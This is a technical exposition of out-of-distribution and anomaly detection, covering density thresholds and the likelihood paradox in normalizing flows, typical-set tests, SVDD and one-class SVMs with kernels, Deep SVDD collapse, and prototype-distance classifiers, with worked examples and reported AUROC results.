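Level sets are optimal only relative to a way of measuring volume, which statisticians call the density's reference measure. Changing coordinates changes this measure.

Suppose a factory makes cubes whose side lengths are spread evenly between 0 and 10 centimetres, so every cube has the same density, 0.1 per centimetre. If the developer records the volume $v = x^3$ instead of the side $x$, the density becomes $1/(30x^2)$, which is 100 times higher for a cube with a side of 1 centimetre than for one with a side of 10. Both densities correctly describe the same cubes, but a rule that rejects the 5% with the lowest volume density rejects exactly those with sides above 9.5 centimetres.

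Replacing each value of a continuous variable by the share of the distribution below it gives a variable with constant density between 0 and 1. Several variables can be transformed one at a time, each conditional on those before it. For the right-hand class in the two-class example, this maps the centre (2, 0) to (0.5, 0.5) and (2, 50) to a point about $10^{-545}$ from the edge of the unit square. Both points now have a density of 1. The difference between open and closed boundaries also disappears, because the whole plane has become a finite square.

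Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, turn this observation into an argument against density thresholds:

1. The vector that a classifier receives is one of many possible descriptions of an object. The same photograph can arrive as raw pixels or in another format that preserves all the information.
2. Being an anomaly is a property of the object, so with unlimited data the verdict should not depend on which invertible description the developer uses.
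3. Densities do depend on the description. When $f$ re-expresses $x$, the density at $x$ is divided by the amount that $f$ stretches space there.
4. This dependence has almost no limits. For any positive continuous score that stays above some fixed positive number, there is a re-expression in which the density of every point equals its score. It needs to change only one coordinate.
5. Knowing the distribution in the new coordinates does not help either. In two or more dimensions, some re-expression leaves the overall density function exactly as it was but swaps the densities of any two chosen points.
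6. A density, even a perfect one, therefore cannot settle what is anomalous without a further reason to prefer one description.

The construction behind step 5 first transforms the distribution into a uniform one over a cube. It then rotates a small region around the midpoint of the two points, by half a turn at their distance from the midpoint, with the angle shrinking farther out. This swaps the points and keeps the distribution uniform, because the rotation preserves volume. Finally, the construction reverses the first step.

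In another example, Le Lan and Dinh draw 15,625 pixels, nearly all of them shades of black from a cube of colours with sides of 10 units. About 1 in 1,000 is white and about 1 in 10,000 is a particular dark grey, each from a cube with sides of 1 unit. (The paper prints the white share as $1001^{-3}$, but its densities follow from 1/1001.) A viewer would pick out the white pixels as odd. But the white and black pixels both have densities of about 0.001, because the black ones are spread over 1,000 times the volume. The grey pixels have a lower density, about 0.0001, so a density threshold rejects them even though a viewer would hardly notice them.

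Most of the dispute concerns step 2. A developer can reply that developers already use knowledge of the problem when choosing coordinates, and that nobody would pick the contorted ones in the proofs. Le Lan and Dinh grant that developers rarely distort their inputs on purpose, but answer that cameras, image processing and downsampling apply transformations that nobody chose with anomalies in mind. This supports a modest reading of the argument, that anyone using a density threshold should justify the choice of coordinates, but it does not show that pixel coordinates are a bad choice.

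The ratio $p_{\text{in}}(x)/p_{\text{out}}(x)$ does not depend on the choice of coordinates, because a change of coordinates divides both densities by the same number. To use the ratio, the developer has to specify what unknown inputs look like. A plain density threshold also relies on such an assumption, since it is the ratio test for unknown inputs spread uniformly in whatever coordinates the data came in. *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) proves that no method can guarantee results better than chance against every possible kind of unknown input, so some such assumption is unavoidable.

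### The likelihood paradox

The reference measure became a practical concern when density thresholds turned out to fail badly on images. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained a flow called Glow on CIFAR-10 and computed the density it assigned to photographs of house numbers from SVHN, which was not in its training data. They repeated the test with a flow trained on FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, using handwritten digits as the unknown inputs. They reported density in bits per dimension, which is $-\log_2 p(x)$ divided by the number of pixel values, so a lower figure means a higher density.

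| Training data | New images of the known kind | Unknown images |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.464 | 2.389 (house numbers) |
| FashionMNIST | 2.958 | 1.833 (handwritten digits) |

The unknown images had higher density in both tests. A difference of 1.075 bits on each of 3,072 values adds up to about 3,300 bits, so a typical house-number image had roughly $10^{994}$ times the density of a typical CIFAR-10 photograph. Researchers who work with these models call $p(x)$ the likelihood of $x$, and the finding became known as the likelihood paradox.

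Nalisnick and colleagues ruled out several simple causes. Histograms showed that densities had shifted for the whole set of house numbers, not just for a few outliers. Two other kinds of model showed the same effect: a PixelCNN, which predicts each pixel from the previous ones, and a variational autoencoder, which encodes images as a few hidden variables and gives an approximate density. The volume term seemed to cause the effect in Glow, but the effect persisted in a version with constant stretching. Averaging five separately trained flows changed almost nothing. The effect occurred in only one direction, since a flow trained on house numbers did not favour CIFAR-10.

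For the version with constant stretching, an approximation explains why the house numbers get the higher density. It predicts that if two datasets have the same mean, the model gives the higher average density to the one with the smaller variance, whatever the model's weights. The two datasets have similar means, and the house numbers have smaller pixel variances in all three colour channels (49.6, 52.7 and 53.6, against 61.9, 59.2 and 68.1 for CIFAR-10). Nalisnick and colleagues describe the house numbers as sitting inside CIFAR-10. They reduced the variance of both datasets by pulling pixel values towards mid-grey, and the density of both rose, as predicted. Among the inputs they tried on their flows, images of a single colour had the highest density.

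### Why the density is high in the wrong place

One explanation concerns entropy, the average of $-\log p(x)$, which measures how varied a distribution is. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, build on an identity from earlier work by Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem. For known inputs with distribution $P$, unknown ones with distribution $Q$ and a model $P_\theta$, the average log-density of the known inputs minus that of the unknown ones equals

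$$D(Q \,\|\, P_\theta) - D(P \,\|\, P_\theta) + H(Q) - H(P).$$

Here $H$ is entropy, and $D$ measures how badly the model fits a distribution, with 0 for a perfect fit. If the model fits $P$ well, $D(P \,\|\, P_\theta)$ is small. The unknown inputs then have a higher average log-likelihood than the known ones whenever their entropy is lower by more than $D(Q \,\|\, P_\theta)$.

Kim and Yoon tested the role of entropy by adding faint random noise to the house numbers and scoring them with Glow. The noise made the images more varied without making them look more or less like CIFAR-10. When the noise had a standard deviation above about 0.01, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, the AUROC rose from near 0 to near 1.

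Zhang and colleagues attribute the paradox to the model's errors instead. The identity connects their explanation to the one from entropy. If house numbers never occur in the distribution of CIFAR-10, a perfect model gives them a density of zero, so $D(Q \,\|\, P_\theta)$ is infinite and low entropy cannot compensate. The paradox therefore requires both unknown inputs of low entropy and a model that wrongly assigns them density. Le Lan and Dinh reply that even slight Gaussian noise makes every density positive everywhere. Their theorems then still apply, but in pixel coordinates the true density of a house number would presumably still be tiny. Their argument shows that a perfect model could fail in some coordinates, but the observed failure on pixels seems to be an error of the model.

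Kirichenko and colleagues trace the error in flows to the coupling layers, which assign high density to an image when they can predict some of its pixels accurately from others. Neighbouring pixels have similar colours in almost any picture, so a flow trained on clothing can also predict the pixels of a handwritten digit it has never seen. The flow learns general patterns shared by most pictures and little about what the pictures show. The architecture can separate two datasets, since flows did so when they were trained explicitly for that task. Narrowing the networks inside the coupling layers, which forced them to learn more about the training images in particular, also reduced the problem.

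*Bayesian Variational Autoencoders for Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019) attributes the failure to using a single set of trained weights when many others would fit the data equally well. The five-flow ensemble is evidence against this explanation for flows, although five models trained in the same way may share a bias.

### The typical set

Even a correct density can be highest where data almost never fall. For a round Gaussian with standard deviation 1 in each of 1,024 dimensions, the density at the mean is about $10^{222}$ times that of an ordinary sample. But samples almost never land near the mean, because so little volume lies there. Nearly all samples lie in a thin shell about $\sqrt{1024} = 32$ from the mean, with 95% of them between 30.6 and 33.4.

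*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) proposes accepting inputs in the typical set, meaning those whose $-\log p(x)$ lies within some margin of its average, the entropy. This rule can reject an input because its density is too high or too low, whereas a level set rejects only inputs whose density is too low.

Whether the ball or the shell is the better region depends on where the unknown inputs fall. The level set that holds 95% of the Gaussian is a ball of radius 33.2. The shell from 30.6 to 33.4 has about 1,000 times the ball's volume, because nearly all the volume lies near the outer edge. The ball is therefore better against unknown inputs spread uniformly. The shell does exclude points closer than 30.6 to the mean, but they make up only about $10^{-36}$ of the ball's volume, so uniformly spread inputs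 almost never fall there. The shell is better against unknown inputs that gather near the mean, as low-contrast images do. The paradox arises on images because real unknown images are far from uniformly spread over pixel space.

The test of Nalisnick and colleagues flags a batch of inputs if its average $-\log p(x)$ differs from the training average by more than a margin set from held-out known data. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, it flagged 42% of batches of two house-number images and all batches of ten, while flagging about 1% of batches of known images. On CIFAR-100, it flagged only about 20% of batches, even with 150 images in each. With Glow trained on the celebrity portraits of CelebA, the densities of CIFAR images matched those of new portraits so closely that no threshold on density could separate the two.

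Kirichenko and colleagues object that in most applications inputs do not arrive in batches that are entirely known or entirely unknown. The theory is also less developed for images than for Gaussians. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) notes that the typical set is hard to extend beyond simple distributions, such as those with independent components, while keeping the guarantee that nearly all samples fall inside it. The typical set also still depends on the reference measure. In coordinates where the density is constant, every input has exactly the average density and passes the test.

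### Repairs and their record

Other researchers kept the density but corrected it. One approach adjusts the density for the image's complexity, measured for example by the size of its compressed file, because simple images get high densities. Another divides the density by that of a second, "background" model. Zhang and Wischik argue in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* that such a ratio is a principled method rather than a patch, which agrees with the invariance argument above.

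Kim and Yoon compared these corrections on ten pairs of datasets, using the same type of flow for all of them. Four of the pairs show how uneven the results were. The figures are AUROCs:

| Score | CIFAR-10 known, house numbers unknown | CelebA known, house numbers unknown | CelebA known, CIFAR-10 unknown | Digits known, clothing unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density alone | 0.026 | 0.016 | 0.582 | 0.979 |
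| Corrected for complexity | 0.794 | 0.800 | 0.574 | 0.341 |
| Typicality, by distance from the shell | 0.934 | 0.941 | 0.597 | 0.006 |
| Typicality, by entropy | 0.887 | 0.949 | 0.608 | 0.969 |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.851 | 0.446 | 0.183 | 0.087 |
| Similarity to training images | 0.995 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Each correction helps a model trained on CIFAR-10 detect house numbers, but most make detection worse where the density alone worked. The last row uses no density, only how closely an image resembles the nearest training image in the features of a network trained on ImageNet. Kim and Yoon's method adds noise to each image in proportion to its dissimilarity and then computes the flow's density, which gives an AUROC of 0.992 on the first pair. When they gave the flow only the noise, without the image, the AUROC was 0.994. On these datasets, the flow did little more than measure the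 amount of noise, which the similarity score had set. The flow raised the AUROC from about 0.76 to between 0.78 and 0.82 when the researchers deliberately weakened the similarity score.

The likelihood ratio's performance depends on the choice of background model. *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models* (2021) tested it on house numbers at different levels of brightness, with CIFAR-10 as the known data. With blurred images as the background, the AUROC fell from 0.995 for very dark house numbers to 0.312 for very bright ones. With randomly altered images, it never exceeded 0.457. Some assumption about unknown inputs is unavoidable, and a wrong one can make detection worse than chance.

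Newer image models have not removed the paradox. Li, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry over Density*, report an AUROC of 0.046 for a likelihood baseline on house numbers against CIFAR-10, and an average of 0.580 over 12 pairs of datasets. They get an average of 0.937 from a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step, but their score uses the behavior of the model's noise predictions across those steps, not the density. Even this score reaches only 0.547 on CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) points out that the earlier repairs all reduce a model to one or a few numbers derived from its overall likelihood, and proposes using the responses of the model's internal parts instead.

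Density thresholds work much better on tabular data, such as sensor readings or medical records. Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026), in *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, ran 14 methods on all 47 tabular datasets of a standard benchmark. A plain threshold on a flow's density had the highest average AUROC, 0.858, ahead of 0.836 for the runner-up. They counted a result as a paradox only if the flow did clearly worse than most of the other methods, which excluded datasets that were hard for every method. Such cases were rare. Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to dimension and correlation, since most of these datasets have fewer than 100 features, and the features are less correlated than neighbouring pixels, so the flow has fewer shortcuts to a high density. Their flow also stretches space by the same amount everywhere, which guarantees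 that the accepted region is bounded.

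## One-class classifiers: learning the boundary without the density

A classifier that thresholds a density uses only one contour of it, but the developer has to estimate the whole density to find that contour. Vladimir Vapnik, a founder of statistical learning theory, advised against solving a harder problem as a step toward solving an easier one. One-class classifiers avoid estimating the density by fitting a region directly around examples of a single class, with few or no counterexamples.

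Developers use one-class classifiers when they cannot gather examples of everything outside the target class. *Uniform Object Generation for Optimizing One-class Classifiers* (Tax and Duin, 2001) gives the example of monitoring a machine, where measurements of normal running are easy to collect but measuring every fault could mean destroying the machine. *One-Class Slab Support Vector Machine* (Fragoso, Scheirer and colleagues) suggests training a separate one-class classifier for each known class and rejecting any input that none of them accepts. A developer can then add a class without retraining the existing classifiers.

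Fitting only the boundary can also help when the training data cover the right area in the wrong proportions. Suppose 99% of a machine's training readings come from idling and 1% from full load, and the two groups form well-separated round Gaussians in the plane with the same spread. A density threshold that rejects 2% of these readings rejects about 1% of the idling group and the entire full-load group. If the machine later runs at full load half the time, the system raises an alarm about half the time. A boundary around the outermost readings includes both groups, regardless of how many readings each contributes.

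### The smallest ball around a class

Support vector data description (SVDD), which Tax and Duin developed, looks for the smallest ball that holds most of the examples. With centre $a$, radius $R$ and training examples $x_1, \dots, x_n$, it solves

$$\min_{R,\,a,\,\xi}\; R^2 + C\sum_i \xi_i \quad\text{subject to}\quad \|x_i - a\|^2 \le R^2 + \xi_i,\;\; \xi_i \ge 0.$$

The slack $\xi_i$ is zero for an example inside the ball and grows as the example moves outside it. The constant $C$ sets how heavily the objective penalizes slack.

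The standard solution gives each constraint a multiplier $\alpha_i$ and sets the derivatives of the combined expression to zero. The derivative in $R$ gives $\sum_i \alpha_i = 1$, the derivative in $a$ gives $a = \sum_i \alpha_i x_i$, and the derivative in $\xi_i$ gives $0 \le \alpha_i \le C$. Substituting these back leaves the dual problem:

$$\max_{\alpha}\; \sum_i \alpha_i\, x_i \cdot x_i - \sum_{i,j} \alpha_i \alpha_j\, x_i \cdot x_j.$$

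This expression is the weighted variance of the examples around their weighted mean, so solving the dual means finding the weights that maximize this variance. Examples strictly inside the ball get a weight of zero. Examples with a positive weight, called support vectors, lie on the surface of the ball or outside it, and those strictly outside have the maximum weight $C$.

The system accepts a new input $z$ if

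$$\|z - a\|^2 = z\cdot z - 2\sum_i \alpha_i\, z \cdot x_i + \sum_{i,j} \alpha_i\alpha_j\, x_i\cdot x_j \;\le\; R^2.$$

Chang, Lee and Lin, in *A Revisit to Support Vector Data Description*, found a gap in this derivation. The derivative in $R$ gives $R(1 - \sum_i \alpha_i) = 0$, which does not constrain the weights if $R = 0$. They repaired the argument by optimising over $R^2$ instead of $R$, and showed that a radius of zero does occur. Increasing $R^2$ by one unit adds 1 to the objective and reduces the slack penalty by at most $nC$, so if $C$ is below $1/n$ the ball shrinks to a point at the mean of the data and the system rejects every other input. Every value of $C$ above 1 gives the same ball, because leaving out even one example would add more to the slack penalty than it removes from $R^2$, so only values between $1/n$ and 1 are useful.

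The same reasoning gives $C$ a practical meaning. Let $\nu = 1/(nC)$, and suppose $k$ examples lie strictly outside the ball. If $kC$ were more than 1, growing the ball would lower the objective, so at the optimum $k$ is at most $\nu n$. Shrinking the ball must not lower the objective either, so at least $\nu n$ examples lie on the surface or outside. With 1,000 examples and $\nu = 0.05$, at most 50 fall outside and at least 50 are on the surface or outside.

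For the right-hand class in the two-class example, unlimited data and $\nu = 0.05$ give a disc of radius 2.45 around (2, 0), which is also the class's minimum volume set. In the machine example, however, the same $\nu$ removes the benefit of ignoring proportions. If the two groups are far apart, the optimal ball leaves out the whole full-load group, because excluding 1% of the readings adds less to the objective than enlarging the ball to include them. With $\nu = 0.01$, the ball reaches both groups but still leaves out about half of the full-load readings. Including nine-tenths of them requires a $\nu$ of about 0.002.

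Tax and Duin's fuller account of 2004 also allows counterexamples, which incur a slack penalty if they fall inside the ball. Counterexamples have negative weights in the formula for the centre, so they push the centre away from themselves. Suppose the class has examples at (−1, 0) and (1, 0), and a counterexample lies at (0, 0.9). The smallest ball around the two class examples has radius 1, is centred at the origin, and contains the counterexample. Including the counterexample in training moves the centre down to (0, −0.106) and increases the radius to 1.006, which puts the counterexample on the surface.

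### A plane between the data and the origin

The one-class support vector machine of Bernhard Schölkopf and colleagues uses a plane instead of a ball. It separates the examples from the origin by as wide a gap as possible:

$$\min_{w,\,\rho,\,\xi}\; \tfrac{1}{2}\|w\|^2 - \rho + \frac{1}{\nu n}\sum_i \xi_i \quad\text{subject to}\quad w\cdot x_i \ge \rho - \xi_i,\;\; \xi_i \ge 0.$$

The system accepts an input if $w \cdot x \ge \rho$, and the plane lies at a distance of $\rho/\|w\|$ from the origin. Setting derivatives to zero gives $w = \sum_i \alpha_i x_i$, where the weights $\alpha_i$ add up to 1 and none exceeds $1/(\nu n)$. The dual problem is to find the weighted average of the examples that lies closest to the origin under these limits. As before, $\nu$ is an upper limit on the share of training examples on the wrong side of the plane and a lower limit on the share of support vectors.

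This machine has an open boundary, since it accepts a half-space. Trained on the right-hand class with $\nu = 0.1$, it accepts every point with $x_1 \ge 0.72$, including (2, 50) and (10, 0). With $\nu = 0.05$, it fails by accepting every input. The leftmost 5% of the class has an average $x_1$ of $-0.06$, which is beyond the origin, so some permitted weighting of the training points puts their average exactly at the origin, making $w$ and $\rho$ both zero.

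The origin represents all unknown inputs here, although nothing about the problem implies that they are located there. Shifting all the data by a constant can change which inputs the machine accepts, whereas the ball moves with the data.

### Which kernels close the region

Both methods use the examples only through dot products, so a developer can replace each $x \cdot y$ with a kernel $K(x, y)$, a function that equals the dot product of the two inputs after some mapping $\Phi$ into another space. The ball or plane then lies in that space, and the accepted region in the input space can take many shapes.

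A polynomial kernel, $K(x,y) = (1 + x \cdot y)^p$, can make the plane accept an absurd region. Suppose $p = 2$ and the training data are two points on a line, at −1 and 1. Each gets a weight of ½, so the score at a point $z$ is $\tfrac12(1+z)^2 + \tfrac12(1-z)^2 = 1 + z^2$. The threshold is the score at the training points, which is 2, so the machine accepts every point with $|z| \ge 1$ and rejects everything between the two training points.

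A ball with a polynomial kernel always gives a closed region, because $\|\Phi(z)\|^2 = (1+\|z\|^2)^p$ grows without limit, which puts distant inputs outside any ball. The region can still include a lot of space with no data. For two examples at (99, 0) and (101, 0), the ordinary ball reaches 1 unit above and below their midpoint, and a polynomial kernel with $p = 9$ extends this to about 3 units. The reach grows roughly as $\sqrt{p}$, so a more flexible kernel gives a looser fit in this case.

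The Gaussian kernel, $K(x,y) = e^{-\|x-y\|^2/c}$, closes the region for both methods. Here $c$ is the width parameter (Tax and Duin write it as $s^2$). Every kernel value is positive, so the threshold $\rho$, which equals the score of a support vector on the plane, is positive too. The weights add up to 1, so the score of an input at distance $\delta$ from the nearest training example is at most $e^{-\delta^2/c}$. An accepted input therefore satisfies

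$$\delta \le \sqrt{c \,\ln(1/\rho)}.$$

In the terms Mendes Júnior and colleagues use for ordinary support vector machines, the one-class machine has a bias of $-\rho$, which is always negative.

The Gaussian kernel also makes the two methods coincide. Since $K(x,x) = 1$ for every input, the first term of the ball's dual is constant, and maximising the rest is the same as minimising $\sum_{i,j} \alpha_i\alpha_j K(x_i,x_j)$, which is the plane's dual. The mapped inputs all lie on the unit sphere around the origin, and a ball and a plane both cut a cap out of a sphere. Hayashi, Fujita and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-classification of one-class classification models using ranking correlation and nearest neighbor*, treat the two as the same method. This holds for the Gaussian kernel but not for the linear one, where the ball's region is closed and the plane's is open.

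Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2018) note in *Deep One-Class Classification* that, with a Gaussian kernel, both methods approach a density level set as the training data grow. The methods therefore differ from density estimation in degree. When the data are plentiful and $\nu$ is not close to zero, the boundary again depends on how common different kinds of input are in the training data.

### What the width does

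The two examples at −1 and 1 show the effect of the width $c$. With no slack, each example has weight ½, and the threshold is the score at either example, $\tfrac12(1 + e^{-4/c})$. The score at the midpoint is $e^{-1/c}$.

| Width $c$ | Score at the midpoint | Threshold | Accepted region |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.368 | 0.509 | Two intervals, each about 0.085 long, from −1 and 1 inwards |
| 8 | 0.882 | 0.803 | One interval, from −1 to 1 |

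The region changes from two pieces to one at $c \approx 1.64$. The two examples alone don't show which shape is right, because the midpoint between them may be a fault if they come from separate operating states of a machine, but is normal if they come from one continuous range.

When the kernel width is tiny, the kernel value between different examples is almost zero. The dual then reduces to minimising $\sum_i \alpha_i^2$, which gives every example the same weight, $1/n$, and the score becomes a kernel density estimate up to a constant factor. The machine's own threshold is then about $1/n$, the score of a training example, and it rejects almost every new input because hardly any other point scores that high.

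When the width $c$ is very large, $K(x,y)$ is close to $1 - \|x-y\|^2/c$. Minimising $\sum_{i,j} \alpha_i\alpha_j K(x_i,x_j)$ then means maximising the weighted variance, which is the dual problem for the ordinary ball. The region becomes that ball again, as it did for $c = 8$ above, where the smallest ball was the interval from −1 to 1.

### Choosing the width without counterexamples

Minimising errors on the known class alone favours accepting everything, so the developer needs some estimate of false acceptances. Tax and Duin generate artificial outliers spread uniformly around the class and minimise

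$$\lambda\,\frac{\text{number of support vectors}}{n} + (1-\lambda)\,\frac{\text{artificial outliers accepted}}{\text{artificial outliers generated}}.$$

The share of training examples that are support vectors estimates the false rejection rate. Removing an example with zero weight leaves the region unchanged, so the system would still accept that example, but removing a support vector may shrink the region enough to exclude it. The estimate was close for a system trained on 400 handwritten threes. Of these, 11% were support vectors, and the system rejected 24 of 200 new threes, or 12%. One of the rejected images was a 13 that an earlier processing step had failed to split.

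The fraction of artificial outliers accepted measures the region's volume, so the criterion favours a small region. This works only if some outliers fall inside the region, and in many dimensions few do, because even a slightly larger shape around the region has many times its volume. Tax and Duin therefore draw the outliers from the smallest ball around the data, which fits more closely than a box. They place each outlier in a random direction from the centre, at a distance equal to the ball's radius times a random number. That number should be $u^{1/d}$, where $u$ is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 and $d$ is the number of dimensions. The paper prints the exponent as $2/d$, which would crowd the points towards the centre.

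They tested the method on photographs of textures, training on 400 patches of one texture, each with 256 pixels. Principal component analysis reduced the number of features before training, and each run used 100,000 artificial outliers. These are the results when the unknown patches came from a second texture in the same image:

| Features kept | Artificial outliers drawn from | Known patches rejected | Unknown patches accepted |
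|---|---|---|---|
| 160 | Ball | 4.9% | 41.9% |
| 35 | Ball | 3.0% | 40.0% |
| 12 | Ball | 6.5% | 15.6% |
| 12 | Box | 1.6% | 50.7% |

With 160 features, almost none of the artificial outliers fell inside any candidate region, so nothing favoured a smaller region and the method selected a very large width. Reducing the number of features fixed this but reopened the boundary, because a ball in 12 dimensions sets no limit along the directions the developer dropped.

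The automatic choice also performed much worse than the best manual setting. With 35 features, its two error rates averaged 21.5%, compared with 8.5% for the best of 12 manual settings. Finding that setting requires real unknown patches, which a developer in this position does not have.

On another image the method accepted 98.9% of the unknown patches. The unknown texture showed shorter versions of the known texture's straws, and its patches formed a tight cluster inside the region of the known class. When Tax and Duin trained on the short straws instead, the results were much better. A tighter boundary around the long straws would not have helped, because it would still have to enclose the space where the short straws lie.

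A developer could instead train an ordinary two-class classifier with the artificial outliers as the second class. Tax and Duin warn that this requires outliers in every direction around the known class and a type of classifier that draws a closed boundary. Otherwise, the classifier may accept inputs far from the class in directions the outliers did not cover. It must also handle artificial outliers that fall inside the known class.

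Even with validation data, the search for good settings can matter more than the choice of method. Fragoso and colleagues trained one-class classifiers on each of the 26 capital letters, described by 16 features, and used the other letters as unknown inputs. They measured the Matthews correlation, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect decisions. With a Gaussian kernel, the median over the letters was 0.11 for the ball and 0.07 for the plane. These are the same method with this kernel, so the difference must come from the settings each search tried and selected. Fragoso and colleagues' own method, which adds a second, parallel plane and rejects inputs whose scores are too high as well as too low, reached 0.39. With a linear kernel it reached only 0.14, and the region it accepted was an open slab.

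### Deep SVDD

Kernel methods need features that already suit the task, and their training cost grows at least with the square of the number of examples. Deep SVDD, which Ruff and colleagues introduced, replaces the fixed mapping $\Phi$ with a neural network $\phi$ and trains its weights $W$ to pull the known class together:

$$\min_{W}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} \|\phi(x_i; W) - c\|^2 + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_{\ell}\|W^\ell\|_F^2.$$

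Here $c$ is a fixed centre, no longer the kernel width, and the last term penalises large weights. An input's score is the squared distance between the network's output and $c$. A second version keeps a radius $R$ and penalises only examples outside it, and the limits on $\nu$ carry over. The first version has no radius, so the developer must set the threshold separately. *Support Vector Data Description for Radar Target Detection* (2026) computes the threshold from a second set of data to get a chosen false-alarm rate.

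Ruff and colleagues trained a Deep SVDD network on one class at a time from MNIST and CIFAR-10 and used the other nine classes as unknown inputs. On MNIST, its average AUROC over the ten classes was 0.948, against 0.913 for the Gaussian-kernel method. On CIFAR-10, both averaged 0.648, although Deep SVDD did better on dogs and the kernel method on frogs. The comparison slightly favored the kernel method, because the researchers chose its kernel width using a tenth of the test images. They also trained the network on photographs of 780 ordinary stop signs and tested it on 270 others and on 20 that an attack algorithm had altered to fool a classifier. The network's AUROC was 0.803, against 0.675 for the kernel method.

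### Collapse

The objective has a useless solution. If the network maps every input to $c$, every distance is zero and the first term of the loss is as small as it can be. The score is then zero for all inputs, so the system accepts everything. Ruff and colleagues call this hypersphere collapse and derive three rules against it:

- The centre must stay fixed at a point other than the output of a network whose weights are all zero. If training could move the centre, it could set all the weights to zero and put the centre at the resulting output. Ruff and colleagues fix the centre at the average output of the network before this training starts.
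- The layers must have no bias terms, which are constants added to the weighted sums. A layer with zero weights and a bias outputs a constant, and later layers can turn that constant into $c$.
- The activations must not level off at a nonzero value, as the sigmoid does at 1. A unit with a very large weight on a feature that is always positive outputs nearly 1 for every input, which works like a bias.

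These rules exclude complete collapse, but a network can obey all three and still discard most of the input. Take the right-hand class in the two-class example, a network consisting of one layer with two outputs and no bias, and a centre at (2, 0). If $w^1$ and $w^2$ are the vectors of weights on the two coordinates, the average loss without the weight penalty is

$$\|2w^1 - c\|^2 + \|w^1\|^2 + \|w^2\|^2.$$

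The minimum is at $w^1 = (0.8, 0)$ and $w^2 = (0, 0)$. Training sets the weights on $x_2$ to zero because $x_2$ averages zero in this class, so it would add variation to the output without bringing it nearer to the centre. The network therefore maps (2, 50) and (2, 0) to the same output, (1.6, 0). A threshold that accepts 95% of the class accepts a vertical strip with $x_1$ between about 0.3 and 4.7, so the boundary is open. The penalty on large weights also pushes the weights on $x_2$ toward zero.

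### Later repairs

The rules also restrict the network. *MADCluster* (2025) argues that a fixed centre and zero biases can limit performance, and describes an alternative called DASVDD. DASVDD trains the network together with a second network that rebuilds the input from the output, then holds both fixed while it updates the centre. If the output were the same for every input, the second network could not rebuild the input, so collapse would increase the training loss. Other methods penalise outputs that vary too little within a batch, or generate artificial outliers close to the known data and train the network to tell the two apart.

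Abu Zaid, Katzke and colleagues (2025), in *On Uniformly Scaling Flows*, found a repair in the density methods. They study normalising flows that stretch space by the same amount everywhere, and prove that fitting one by maximum likelihood, with a suitable Gaussian, amounts to minimising

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \|\phi(x_i) - c\|^2 - \ln\left|\det \frac{\partial \phi}{\partial x}\right|.$$

The first term is the Deep SVDD objective. The second replaces the penalty on large weights and grows without limit as the flow shrinks any direction towards zero, so collapse would make the loss infinite. Adding it to the one-layer example gives a weight of 0.91 on the first coordinate and 0.71 on the second. The output for (2, 50) is then 35 units from the centre, and the accepted region is an ellipse.

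A flow has this protection, but it needs as many outputs as inputs, so it cannot compress an image into a short list of features. Training can also cause the opposite problem by continually inflating the determinant. Abu Zaid and colleagues counter this by adding a prior distribution that discourages extreme values of the determinant.

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Maximum Margin Deep Anomaly Detection*, prevent collapse with a small number of labelled anomalies. They train the network to map known examples inside one sphere and the anomalies outside a larger sphere with the same centre, and to widen the gap between the two. Apart from the weight penalty, the loss is negative if the network separates the two groups widely enough, but at least zero if it maps everything to the centre. The centre and radius become weights of the last layer, so they can be trained with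 the rest of the network. The decision boundary lies between the two spheres. The method needs labelled anomalies, which one-class classification was meant to do without, and these cover only the kinds of unknown input that someone has already collected.

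## Distance to prototypes and neighbours

One-class classifiers find a region by optimisation. A developer can get a similar region with much less work by averaging each class's training examples to form a prototype, then measuring how far a new input lies from each prototype. A nearest class mean classifier assigns each input to the class with the nearest prototype.

This classifier has an open boundary, because some prototype is always the nearest, however far away it is. In the two-class example, the classifier is the nearest-centre rule, which labels (2, 50) "right". Rejecting every input farther than $r$ from all the prototypes closes the boundary, because the acceptance region becomes a union of balls of radius $r$, one per class. With $r = 2.45$, the system accepts 95% of each class and rejects (2, 50) and (10, 0), but it still labels the ambiguous point (0, 0).

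Bendale and Boult (2014) warn against converting the distances into confidences before applying a threshold. The usual conversion applies softmax to minus half the squared distances. In the two-class example, this gives exactly the same confidences as earlier, including 0.9997 at (2, 50), so a threshold on them leaves the boundary open.

Their own classifier, Nearest Non-Outlier, scores class $i$ by

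$$1 - \frac{\|W^\top x - W^\top \mu_i\|}{\tau},$$

where $\mu_i$ is the class mean, $W$ a learned linear transformation and $\tau$ the maximum distance. It rejects an input if no class has a positive score. Adding a class takes only the computation of one more mean. Bendale and Boult tested it on ImageNet photographs with 500 known and 500 unknown categories, where it improved on the plain nearest class mean by almost 74%.

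### A radius for each class

A single maximum distance suits classes that are equally spread out. If the left-hand class had a standard deviation of 0.2 instead of 1, a disc of radius 0.49 would hold 95% of it, but a disc with the shared radius of 2.45 would cover 25 times the area.

Zhang, Xu and Lin (2020), in *Deep Open Intent Classification with Adaptive Decision Boundary*, learn a separate radius for each class. Their system sorts messages to a chat assistant by intent, such as "book a flight", and has to notice messages whose intent is not on its list. They first train BERT, a language model, to classify the known intents. They then compute the mean $c_k$ of each class's feature vectors $z_i$ and choose the radii $\Delta_k$ to minimise

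$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big|\,\|z_i - c_{y_i}\| - \Delta_{y_i}\Big|.$$

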